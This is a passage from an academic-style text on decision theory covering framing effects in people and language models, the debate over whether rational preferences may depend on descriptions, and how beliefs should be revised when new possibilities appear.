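| Version | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option |
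|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Lives lost (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% |

On the usual reading, the sure option leaves 200 people alive in both versions, and the gamble saves 200 on average. Someone who maximises expected utility over the number of survivors should answer both versions the same way, yet the share choosing the sure option fell by 50 percentage points. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 11 points between groups of this size.

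Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, in which people value gains and losses from a reference point and each further life counts for less. Suppose, for illustration, that saving n lives is worth √n and losing n lives is worth −√n. Saving 200 for certain is then worth 14.1, which is better than the gamble's ⅓ × √600 = 8.2. Losing 400 for certain is worth −20, which is worse than the gamble's ⅔ × (−√600) = −16.3. The wording changes the reference point because readers tend to count from 600 deaths when the options say how many people will be saved, and from no deaths when they say how many will die.

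Later studies found an effect in the same direction, but usually a smaller one. In 2014 the Many Labs project, led by Richard Klein, repeated the problem with about 6,000 people in 36 samples. It found an effect of about 0.6, roughly half the original 1.1, on a standard scale where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers on many kinds of framing found an average effect of about 0.3, with large differences between experimental designs. The majority does not always switch sides, as Fisher (2020) notes in *Rationalising Framing Effects*, but the shift towards the gamble under the loss wording is very robust.

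### Whether "200" means at least 200

The two sure options are equivalent only if "200" means exactly 200 and "400" means exactly 400. If readers take both numbers as minimums, the first option saves at least 200 people and the second saves at most 200. It would then be sensible to prefer the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

In 2014 the psychologist David Mandel published three experiments on this reading, which Fisher reviews. In the first two, adding "exactly" to the sure options left no significant framing effect, and adding "at least" produced a large one. The second also tested the numbers without either qualifier, which produced a medium-sized effect. In the third, the framing effect disappeared when Mandel spelled out the whole result of the sure option, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". The effect also appeared only among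 participants who said they had read the numbers as minimums.

Simmons and Nelson repeated Mandel's second experiment but found a significant effect even with "exactly". Mandel replied that their results did not differ significantly from his, and that their participants seemed to barely distinguish exact numbers from minimums. Chick, Reyna and Corbin also found an effect with "exactly", despite adding instructions meant to make participants read the numbers as exact. Mandel's third experiment cannot settle the matter, because stating both halves of the result also puts positive and negative wording into each version. Fisher concludes that the "at least" reading may explain part of the effect, and the failed replications make it hard to claim that it explains more.

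Descriptions can carry different information even when the numbers are exact. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a treatment after which 85 per cent of patients survive for at least five years, or 15 per cent die within five years. These statements are logically equivalent, but speakers do not choose between them at random, so a listener can learn something from the choice. McKenzie and colleagues call two descriptions information equivalent only if they convey the same information relevant to the decision, which is harder for an experimenter to achieve than logical equivalence. The next chapter discusses whether it is irrational for preferences to depend on wording.

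### Dividing acts and events

Tversky and Kahneman also varied how people divided a problem into separate decisions. They told 150 people to look at two decisions before making either. In the first, 84 per cent took a sure gain of $240 over a 25 per cent chance of $1,000. In the second, 87 per cent took a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Taken together, the two popular choices give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The two unpopular choices give a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. Only 3 per cent chose that pair, but when another 86 people saw the pairs already added up, all of them chose it.

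This is the danger in making decisions one at a time. Each decision was a manageable small world, but most people's choices in the two small worlds combined into an act that nobody would take in the larger one.

Dividing an event into stages can also change people's choices. In a two-stage game, players had a 25 per cent chance of reaching the second stage, where they would get either $30 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $45. They had to choose before the first stage, and 74 per cent of 85 people chose the $30. Multiplying the probabilities gives an equivalent choice between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $45, but only 42 per cent of 81 people chose the $30 in that form. One participant in ten played for real money. People seem to have ignored the state in which the game ends early, since both options give nothing there, and then treated the $30 as certain.

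Those experiments stated the probabilities. When people have to judge them, the answer can depend on how finely the question divides the event. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. The average answer was 58 per cent. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the average answers were 22, 18 and 33 per cent, which add up to 73. Tversky and Koehler called this unpacking. In their theory, the judged probability of A as against B is

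P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Because s belongs to the description and not to the event, the parts of an event can have more support in total than the whole.

The short question and the long one cover the same deaths, but the long one reminds people of causes they might have overlooked. The resulting difference in probability can change an agent's choice. A bet worth 10 units of utility if the death was natural, and nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of 5.8 under the short question's probability and 7.3 under the long one's. An agent offered a sure 6.5 instead would decline the bet in the first case and take it in the second.

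Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found a related effect, partition dependence, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They proposed that people who assign probabilities to a list of events start by treating the events as equally likely, as the Laplace rule does, and then adjust too little. Suppose, for illustration, that someone whose considered view is that rain has a probability of 0.2 moves only halfway from the equal split to that value. With the list "rain, no rain", the answer is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.35. If the list divides "no rain" into three kinds of dry weather, the answer falls to ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.225, although the description of rain has not changed. Across five studies, Fox and Clemen found that answers were biased towards an equal split. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but experts in decision analysis also showed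 it. The economists David Ahn and Haluk Ergin later built a model of choices that depend on such divisions, which a later chapter explains.

### Gain and loss wording in language models

A large language model is a program, trained on text, that can answer questions and give advice. Researchers can ask it the same question in many separate conversations, with no memory of earlier answers, so they can directly measure how much its answers vary by chance.

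*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used 240 scenarios about decisions such as whether to adopt a treatment or make an investment. Each had a gain wording, such as an 80 per cent chance of success, and a loss wording, such as a 20 per cent chance of not succeeding. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and their answers changed with the wording in 32.4 per cent of comparisons. Nearly all these changes were into or out of "uncertain", most often from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. Switches between "yes" and "no" occurred in only 0.63 per cent of comparisons.

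Random variation explains little of this. When three of the models answered the same question repeatedly, their answers disagreed 7.1 per cent of the time, compared with 34.3 per cent across the two wordings. The wordings are logically equivalent, and two reviewers checked that nothing else differed, but the wordings may still convey different information. A user who asks about a 40 per cent chance of failure may be more worried than one who mentions a 60 per cent chance of success, and an adviser could reasonably take that into account.

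Stating both probabilities in a common form reduced the disagreement to 6.7 per cent, about the level of chance. Instructing the models to rely on the underlying probabilities reduced it only to 22.8 per cent. Using a common form is useful, but it removes most of the difference between the two questions, so the result does not show that wording had stopped affecting the models' answers.

That study's newest models were recent, though stronger ones have since replaced them. GPT-5 changed its answer in 33 per cent of comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in 23 per cent each. The older GPT-4o-mini changed its answer in 63 per cent.

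*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested older models, which answered without reasoning first, on a closer copy of the disease problem. The problems covered four topics (a disease, a reserve fund, storm damage and a wildfire), each worded both as gains and as losses. The models could sometimes read up to four cards with more details about the options before choosing.

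| Model | Safe choice, gain wording | Safe choice, loss wording | Gap in points | Gap with up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

Without cards, four of the six gaps exceed the 50-point gap that Tversky and Kahneman found in people. Each figure is based on 120 answers per wording, so chance cannot explain gaps this large. The paired versions state the same facts but, like the original problem, allow the "at least" reading. The last column is harder to interpret because most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble. A model that read them might therefore choose the safe option under either wording, even if it was still sensitive to framing.

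The study also gave the scenarios to 198 students. When they decided after opening at most one card, they chose the safe option 19 percentage points less often in the loss scenarios than in the gain scenarios. But the students saw each topic in only one wording and always answered the gain scenarios first, so the effect of framing can't be separated from the effects of topic and order.

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that across 3,280 responses, the share choosing one option rose from 4.3 to 68.8 per cent after a change to the prompt that the paper calls logically equivalent. The experiment used only one wording of each prompt, so some feature of the sentences other than the framing could have caused the shift.

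*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles and variations of them. Gain and loss framing and the order of the options barely affected models trained for mathematical reasoning, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both strongly affected conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, which were more sensitive to framing than the people were.

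Swapping the order of two options changes only how the choice is described, so that part of the result is clear. The framing part seems to test something else. Ge and colleagues count an agent as consistent if it makes opposite choices in the gain and loss versions. That makes sense if a 70 per cent chance of winning $100 becomes a 70 per cent chance of losing $100, but then the outcomes have changed as well as their description. A model that passes this test handles losses as consistently as gains, but it might still respond differently to "200 saved" and "400 dead". Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models that passed, changed its advice in 32.6 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons. The gambles also have a payoff that a model can calculate, whereas the requests for advice don't specify how much the user would mind a bad result.

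Ge and colleagues also replaced stated probabilities with lists of past payoffs, which changed the conversational models' choices far more than those of the leading reasoning models. These descriptions are not quite equivalent either, since in one example a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of $100 appears as a history in which it paid out 15 times in 20, or 75 per cent.

### Whether a model's preferences are stable

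Framing experiments test one choice at a time. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether a model's choices fit together into a single utility function. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and made them answer "A" or "B". They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

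P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of ½, the better one wins 84 per cent of the time. Noise is therefore part of the model. Larger language models fitted it better, and in the largest fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle.

The researchers tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were sensitive to wording. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question and relabelled the options, without changing the outcomes. The resulting utilities correlated strongly with the original ones. This is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable, but when outcomes differ as much as a kayak and an asteroid impact, the correlation can stay high even if many close comparisons reverse. None of the changes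 replaced gain wording with loss wording.

Close comparisons depended on the order of the options. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever came first. When the amount was $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000, it chose the car in both. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, and average over the two orders. But a preferential gap, as in Thornley's example of the egg and the album, would produce the same answers. To distinguish it from indifference, the researchers would also need to try adding a few dollars to the $3,000.

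The same method produced the finding that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) questioned such findings in *Randomness, Not Representation* by changing the answer scale. GPT-4o also favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries when a five-point scale offered that option.

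The second scale adds an option, so the two formats present different choices, not one choice described in two ways. Khan and colleagues conclude that forced choices can create apparent preferences. However, a model that had no preference and simply picked a letter should split evenly between the options once the researchers average over both orders. The neutral answer could also be what training has taught the model to say about human lives, since Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny such preferences if asked outright. The two formats give different results, but the experiments don't show which would better predict what the model does when lives are at stake.

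Khan and colleagues also tested five models from 2024 on 180 survey questions about values. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of the full text of an answer, often shifted the average response by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). Here the versions of each question were equivalent, and noise is an unlikely explanation because the researchers used the models' least random setting and averaged three runs.

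Other changes in the study altered more than the wording. When models compared cover letters written in different cultural styles, asking them for reasons before the rating had an effect of 0.77 for one cultural dimension and 0.015 for another. Asking a model to answer as a job applicant instead of a hiring manager also changed its ratings. Neither result shows that a preference depends on wording alone, because reasoning can change a judgement for good reasons, and applicants and managers may want different things from a letter.

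*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) also mixes changes in wording with added information. It infers from a model's choices how much the model would pay for features such as a higher floor. Across three paraphrases and both option orders, these amounts varied somewhat for GPT-4o and most for a Llama model. Another test added to the description of the harbour view that famous people keep beautiful boats there. This is new information, so a higher price for the view would not be a framing effect.

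A model's answers to different kinds of question can also conflict. If it values one item at $300 and another at $240, its answers about pairs should imply that $60 makes up for getting the second instead of the first at the same price. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) concludes that models' valuations of single items and their answers about pairs of offers do not fit one utility function in dollars. If a system uses a model to turn a person's stated wishes into numbers, the utility function it assigns to that person would then depend on which kind of question the designer chose.

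Even when a model's answers to forced-choice questions are consistent, they may have little influence on its behaviour in other tasks. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the forced-choice method with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. The researchers then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the model's favoured outcomes 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

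A direct appeal to try hard won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so the models could have done better work. They also produced worse work when success would fund something harmful, which shows that they responded to some consequences. The promise may have had no effect because the models did not believe it, or because they already tried equally hard for any acceptable cause. In either case, a utility function fitted to a model's answers about outcomes did not predict how well the model would work to bring those outcomes about.

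## Whether rational preferences may depend on descriptions

When people change their choice because an experimenter reworded the question, psychologists usually call them irrational for violating description invariance, the principle that preferences shouldn't depend on how options are described. This principle is hard to dispute for an agent that knows everything. But ordinary agents often don't know that two descriptions refer to the same option, may learn something from a speaker's choice of words, and sometimes have no settled preference that rewording could change.

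### What the agent has to know

Fisher (2023), in *Description invariance*, begins with an agent that is perfectly rational and knows everything. Such an agent cannot rate Cicero's speeches above Tully's, because it knows that both names belong to the same Roman orator. If V(d) is the value the agent gives to whatever the description d picks out, then

V(d₁) = V(d₂) whenever d₁ and d₂ pick out the same thing.

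A history student who doesn't know that Cicero was Tully may admire the speeches he knows as Cicero's and think less of the legal defences he knows as Tully's. His preferences are rational, although he is missing a fact. Fisher shows, however, that it is too lenient to require equal values only when the agent knows that two descriptions refer to the same thing. A customer tries on several dresses without knowing that the yellow one is by Givenchy, a label she admires. The shop assistant then asks how well it fitted, calling it either "the yellow one" or "the Givenchy one". If she rates the fit higher under the second name, her ignorance doesn't excuse the difference, because she has already tried the dress on and the maker's name is no evidence of how well it fitted.

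For an agent with imperfect knowledge, Fisher allows different values only if

- the agent does not know that the descriptions share an object,
- it believes that they may refer to different objects with different properties, and
- those differences, if they were real, would justify the different values.

The student meets all three conditions, and the customer fails the last.

Fisher also makes the principle depend on how the agent understood each description at the time. Someone who reads that a basketball player "made 40 per cent of his shots", or "missed 60 per cent", may take the number as a minimum, as some readers of the disease problem seem to do. A player who made at least 40 per cent could be better than one who missed at least 60 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman proposed a stricter test in 1986, which says that if an agent would decide on reflection that two descriptions present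 the same problem, it should make the same choice under both even without reflecting. Fisher replies that comparing two descriptions is a different task from answering one, and may lead the agent to read the numbers differently.

Fisher admits that this is speculative. It also makes violations hard to prove, since people may be unable to report how they read a sentence, and a defender can always explain a suspicious pair of answers by saying that the reading changed. Experimenters can make this explanation less plausible by writing "exactly" in front of the numbers, as Mandel did.

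### The case for invariance

The simplest argument against letting preferences depend on descriptions is that preferences are about things, not words. A patient who accepts a treatment gets the same treatment however the doctor described it. Replacing one name for a thing with another should therefore not affect the result, a requirement logicians call extensionality. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought it "so elemental that we hardly notice it" (quoted in Gold and List 2002, *Framing as Path-Dependence*). An agent that violates it would also struggle to make decisions. If it values a treatment at 8 under one name and at 4 under another, and the alternative is worth 6, then by its own values it should both accept the treatment and refuse it.

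Such an agent is also easy to control. Whoever words the question can get either answer from it without lying or changing what is on offer. Gold and List describe a casino experiment in which a similar inconsistency cost players money, although the experimenters varied the task instead of the description. One gamble offered an 80 per cent chance of winning $2, the other offered a 20 per cent chance of winning $9, and players lost 50 cents if they didn't win. Of the players who preferred to play the first, 81 per cent set a higher selling price on the second. Some of them kept paying the experimenters to switch between the two gambles without ever playing either.

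Tversky and Kahneman also appealed to people's own standards, claiming that people tend to obey the principle once they see that two descriptions are equivalent. Fisher cites three studies in which people usually stopped giving different judgements after considering both versions. McKenzie and colleagues report a similar result for the disease problem. When participants read both versions one after the other, 71 per cent chose the sure option under the gain wording and 55 per cent under the loss wording, and only about a fifth gave inconsistent answers.

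People who answered two versions of the same problem differently often stood by their answers. In two experiments that Deborah Frisch published in 1993, only 69 and 47 per cent of such participants said that the two versions should be treated alike. McKenzie and colleagues asked their participants to rate, from −3 to 3, how reasonable it was to answer the two versions differently. The average rating was 1.3 among those who had done so and 0.1 among the others. Reading arguments for and against invariance hardly changed the ratings. These ratings cover only the 53 per cent of participants who passed a comprehension test, and McKenzie and colleagues mention that a study by Nielsen and Rehbeck had rather different results.

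The evidence therefore supports Tversky and Kahneman's claim about what most people do when they see both descriptions, but not their claim about what the rest wish they had done. Even if it supported both, it wouldn't settle whether rational preferences may depend on descriptions, because a principle can be sound even if many people reject it. The arguments from extensionality and control don't depend on how many people accept the principle.

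### What a choice of words gives away

In another experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, just over half of the participants thought it would be in a patient's interest to be influenced by whether a doctor said "80 per cent cured" or "20 per cent remain sick". Supporters of invariance can agree with them, because the doctor may have had a reason for choosing those words.

Speakers choose such words in regular ways. McKenzie and colleagues describe a study in which each participant poured water from a full cup into an empty one and was then asked to set down either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". Participants were more likely to set down the cup that had started full when asked for a half-empty one. In another study, people describing a research team's record were more likely to mention its successes if the team was strong than if it was weak.

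A listener who knows how speakers choose between equivalent descriptions can learn from their choice. Suppose that 85 per cent of patients survive for five years on a new treatment, and a patient thinks the figure for the old treatment is equally likely to be 75 or 90 per cent. She knows that doctors say "85 per cent survive" 80 per cent of the time when the new treatment is better and 40 per cent of the time when it is worse. Otherwise they say "15 per cent die".

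- If she hears "survive", the probability that the new treatment is better is (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3. The old treatment's expected survival rate is 2/3 × 75 + 1/3 × 90 = 80 per cent, so she takes the new one.
- If she hears "die", the probability is (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 1/4. The expected rate is 1/4 × 75 + 3/4 × 90 = 86.25 per cent, so she keeps the old one.

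Her choice depends on the wording, and she would be mistaken to ignore it. Levy (2022), in *Framing provides reasons*, treats such framing as implicit testimony that a rational agent should take into account.

An experiment with the basketball player suggests that inferences like these can produce a framing effect by themselves. One group rated the player's value to a team and rated him higher under the "made" wording. A second group read one wording or the other and guessed the shooting record of a typical player, and those who read "made" tended to guess lower. A third group saw the player's full record, both made and missed, along with a guess from someone in the second group. They valued him more highly if the guess came from someone who had read "made", although they had never seen that wording on its own. In another experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller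 effect, presumably because they already knew what a typical record looks like, but they were as sensitive as anyone else to the wording of a medical question.

All of this is consistent with description invariance. The patient has the same preferences throughout, but the two conversations give her different evidence. If she learned that the doctor had tossed a coin to choose the words, she would expect a survival rate of 82.5 per cent from the old treatment either way, and would take the new one. She would also learn nothing from the words if they came from a salesman who always says "survive". Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, concludes more generally that if two descriptions are not really equivalent, we can infer nothing about rationality from different responses to them.

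McKenzie and colleagues use this to question what laboratory results show about everyday life. They borrow the psychologist David Funder's 1987 distinction between errors, which violate a norm in a task an experimenter has constructed, and mistakes, which are misjudgements that matter in ordinary conditions. Visual illusions produce errors, but they come from habits of seeing that work well among solid objects. A man who regained his sight after forty years of blindness did not experience one well-known illusion, and his vision was worse for it. Similarly, when experimenters assign wordings at random, they remove the information that wording usually carries, but participants still respond as they would to a doctor or a friend.

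The explanation fits judgements of a single treatment or player better than it fits the disease problem. Each version of the disease problem describes both programmes in the same terms, so "saved" would have to convey something that favours the sure option over the gamble. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that it does. They argue instead that participants in that problem may not have had a preference that the wording could reverse.

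### Choices without a settled preference

If an agent prefers one option to another but changes its choice when only the wording changes, at least one of its choices must be worse by its own standards. This does not follow if the agent has no preference between the options. In *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie argue that rational agents often have no such preference, because their values are imprecise or conflict.

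In one of the group's examples of imprecision, an agent gives one feature between two and three times as much weight as another, with no exact figure. Suppose the options are flats, the first feature is location, and the second is size. The fourth flat is an addition to the example.

| Flat | Location | Size | Total if location counts double | Total if location counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
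| A | 5 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 14 | 18 |
| C | 4 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 19.5 |
| D | 4.9 | 5 | 14.8 | 19.7 |

A is better than B on either weighting, so no advertisement should persuade the agent to take B instead. Its values do not rank A against C. If it takes A after reading an advertisement that stresses location, and C after one that stresses size, neither choice is worse than the alternative. Like Thornley's owner of the egg and the album, the agent has a preferential gap between A and C and is not indifferent. McKenzie and colleagues see no reason why rationality should require values precise enough to rank every pair of options.

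The disease problem allows a framing effect even without such gaps. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so an agent that cares only about the average is indifferent and may choose either one under either wording. Most participants were probably not indifferent, since the large majorities under each wording suggest that they cared about risk.

Gaps in an agent's preferences make single choices harmless, but a series of choices can still harm the agent. As with the egg and the album, an agent that holds A could swap it for C after one advertisement and C for D after another, and end up with a flat the same size as A in a slightly worse location. The advertiser has made the agent worse off without ever offering it a flat worse than the one it held. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that choices can be unobjectionable separately but bad in combination. They suggest that people protect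 themselves by carrying an arbitrary first choice forward into later decisions. Thornley's rule against choosing anything worse than an option already turned down would also prevent the swap for D.

This defence concerns choices more than preferences. The agent choosing between flats has the same incomplete ranking whichever advertisement it reads, and the wording only determines what it chooses when that ranking doesn't compare the flats. Its preferences therefore still satisfy description invariance. To show that a real framing effect is of this kind, an experimenter would need evidence that the agent's ranking doesn't compare the options. Different answers under different wordings are not enough, because a badly confused agent would give them too.

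### Macbeth's two preferences

In 2022, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez rejected the principle more directly, arguing that an agent can rationally prefer an act under one description and not under another while knowing that both describe the same act. In his example, Shakespeare's Macbeth prefers bravely taking the throne to backing down, but also prefers doing his duty to King Duncan, his kinsman and guest, to murdering him. Macbeth knows that taking the throne means murdering the king, and that doing his duty means backing down.

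Agamemnon prefers following the goddess Artemis's will (A) to failing his ships and people (B), and prefers B to murdering his daughter (C), although he knows that A and C are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. In his view, people have preferences only over outcomes under some description, never over bare outcomes. Each description draws attention to certain reasons, and he thinks someone facing a complicated decision should respond to all of these reasons.

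Several commentators replied that Bermúdez had mistaken the considerations behind a preference for the preference itself. Guala (2022), in *Consistent preferences, conflicting reasons, and rational evaluations*, says that a rational agent must weigh its reasons coherently as well as identify them. *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives* (Weisel and Zultan, 2022) similarly distinguishes preferences over outcomes from preferences over aspects of outcomes, and treats framing cases like Macbeth's as ordinary trade-offs. Suppose Macbeth values the crown at 8, the murder at −10, and doing nothing at 0. Killing Duncan is worth 8 if he considers only the crown, −10 if he considers only the murder, and −2 if he considers both. Only −2 is the value of the whole act, and it stays the same however Macbeth describes the killing.

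In *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, Lau interprets the two preferences as general ones that hold when all else is equal. Someone who prefers coffee to tea in this sense may still choose tea when the coffee is watery and overpriced. Similarly, Agamemnon can prefer failing his fleet to murdering his daughter, all else being equal, and still judge that he should sacrifice her in this case.

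Sher and McKenzie are more sympathetic. They point out that an agent may accept two ways of ranking its options without having any principle for combining them. Their example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who is torn between looking after his mother and leaving to fight the Nazis. Likewise, if the crown is worth somewhere between 5 and 15 to Macbeth, killing Duncan scores anything from −5 to 5, and he has no overall preference. Sher and McKenzie agree with Bermúdez that such a person needs to see the problem from both sides, but they think the difficulty is that the person's ranking is incomplete. They say the leading formal theories do not explain how to combine conflicting values rationally.

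*Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* (Fisher, 2022) objects to the claim that people have preferences only over described outcomes. It argues that Bermúdez's agents know their two descriptions apply to the same outcome, neutrally understood. If Macbeth can think of the killing neutrally enough to know this, he can also ask how much he wants it.

Bermúdez gives a more everyday example, in which a person tempted by a small reward now resists by describing the wait for a larger one as "having successfully resisted temptation". Lau answers that if resisting has value, that value was part of the outcome all along, and the person had left it out. Lau accepts that a way of thinking can affect results, as when people who believe that intelligence can grow are more likely to succeed at a project. But the agent is then choosing the project together with a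 mindset, which is a different option from the project without it, so extensionality still holds.

The critics seem to be right about preferences between acts. Macbeth can either kill Duncan or not, and if he prefers killing him under one description and sparing him under another, those preferences don't settle which he should do. Bermúdez's examples make a better case for looking at an act under several descriptions before choosing, since Macbeth would decide badly if he thought only about the crown.

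### The order in which questions arise

Gold and List ask which condition of rationality an agent must break for framing to affect its decisions. Their agent considers propositions one at a time. It has an initial disposition to accept or reject each one, which is the judgement it would make if it considered that proposition alone. But if the propositions it has already accepted imply an answer, it adopts that answer even when its disposition differs. Gold and List call this a modus ponens decision process, after the rule of logic that derives Q from "P" and "if P then Q".

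An agent may be disposed to accept three propositions that cannot all be true:

- P: this programme saves some people for certain.
- If P, then Q: if it saves some people for certain, we should adopt it.
- Not Q: we should not adopt it.

| Step | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | accepts P | accepts "not Q" |
| 2 | accepts "if P, then Q" | accepts P |
| 3 | must accept Q | must reject "if P, then Q" |

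The agent adopts the programme in the first order and refuses it in the second, although its dispositions are the same in both. Its dispositions are implicitly inconsistent, meaning that the conflict appears only when it works out what its views imply. They would be explicitly inconsistent if it were disposed to accept both Q and "not Q", which it never was. Gold and List prove that this kind of agent can reach opposite verdicts on a proposition in two different orders if and only if its dispositions are implicitly inconsistent about that proposition.

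They apply the result to the disease problem by giving the agent two principles. The first is that saving some people for certain is better than risking saving nobody. The second is that condemning some people to death for certain is worse than taking a chance that might let everybody live. The word "saved" brings the first principle to mind, so the agent picks the sure option. The word "die" brings the second to mind, so it picks the gamble. The agent notices the contradiction only if it also considers that the two versions describe the same programmes, so it could hold both principles for years without noticing.

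The theorem identifies what makes order matter. Gold and List also suggest that wording sets the order, but they do not test this. The result also depends on treating the principles as strict. If the agent holds them only when all else is equal, as Lau proposes for Agamemnon, they do not contradict each other, and neither implies a verdict on a programme to which both apply. The agent then faces a conflict of values rather than a logical error. The word "saved" may still sway its choice, but the agent can no longer claim that its principles required that choice.

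### What ideal and limited agents must do

Description invariance holds without exception as a condition on the preferences of an agent that knows everything, because such an agent recognises every equivalence and can learn nothing from a speaker's choice of words. But knowledge does not make values more precise. The agent could know every fact about flats A and C and still not rank them, so its choice between them could vary with the advertisement. To require the same choice under every description, we must also assume that its preferences are complete and that it is not indifferent.

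A limited agent cannot be held to the same standard, because meeting it would require working out everything its views imply. Fisher's version of the principle is more reasonable. The agent may value one thing differently under two descriptions if, as it understands them, they might refer to things that differ in a way that matters to the evaluation. It should also treat a speaker's wording as evidence when the speaker chose it for a reason. Once the agent learns that two descriptions refer to the same thing and that the choice between them carried no information, neither justification applies. If its principles still recommend different acts, it has to give up one of those principles or allow exceptions.

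A practical test would be to tell the agent that a coin flip decided the wording, state every outcome exactly, and charge a small fee for switching options. An agent that pays to switch from the gamble to the sure option under one wording, then pays to switch back under the other, ends up with the original gamble, minus two fees. This is a loss whether or not the agent's preferences are complete.

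## Revising beliefs and utilities when new possibilities appear

Discovering that the sixth egg may be hard-boiled adds a state to the omelette table, whereas rewording the table adds nothing. Decision theorists call it awareness growth when an agent comes to recognise a possibility or distinction that its list of states or outcomes had left out. The cook must now assign a probability to the new state and a utility to each act's outcome in it, and decide which old opinions to keep. A popular rule for revising probabilities has counterexamples, and even the most general theorem on revising utilities leaves a good deal open.

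### Why conditioning is not enough

Bayesian agents normally learn by conditioning. If an agent with probability function P learns that A is true, its new probability for any proposition B is P(A and B) ÷ P(A). As Steele and Stefánsson (2021) explain in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, this rule makes the agent certain of A and leaves its probabilities conditional on A unchanged.

The rule works only if A already has a probability, and "the egg is hard-boiled" did not. Giving that proposition a prior probability of zero doesn't help, because conditioning on anything else would leave it at zero, and conditioning on the proposition itself would mean dividing by zero. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, observe that conditioning can only shrink the set of possibilities an agent takes seriously, whereas discoveries often enlarge it. Columbus, for example, could plan for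 shipwreck, turning back or reaching India, but not for finding a continent he had never thought of.

### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø propose that an agent who becomes aware of a new possibility should scale down the probabilities of the old ones in proportion. Suppose the cook thought the egg was good with probability 0.8 and rotten with probability 0.2, then realizes it could be hard-boiled and gives that a probability of 0.1. The old probabilities become 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so "good" is still four times as probable as "rotten". If the cook later rules out a hard-boiled egg, conditioning restores 0.8 and 0.2. The proposal is called reverse Bayesianism because it reverses conditioning.

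Karni and Vierø derive it from preferences. Their main axiom for new outcomes is that if two acts have the same outcome in every new state, the agent should rank them as it did before. Suppose the cook was indifferent between a bet that wins a prize if the egg is rotten and one that gives a one-in-four chance of the prize if it is good. Neither bet pays anything if the egg is hard-boiled, so the cook should still be indifferent. The new P(rotten) must therefore be a quarter of the new P(good), which is the old ratio.

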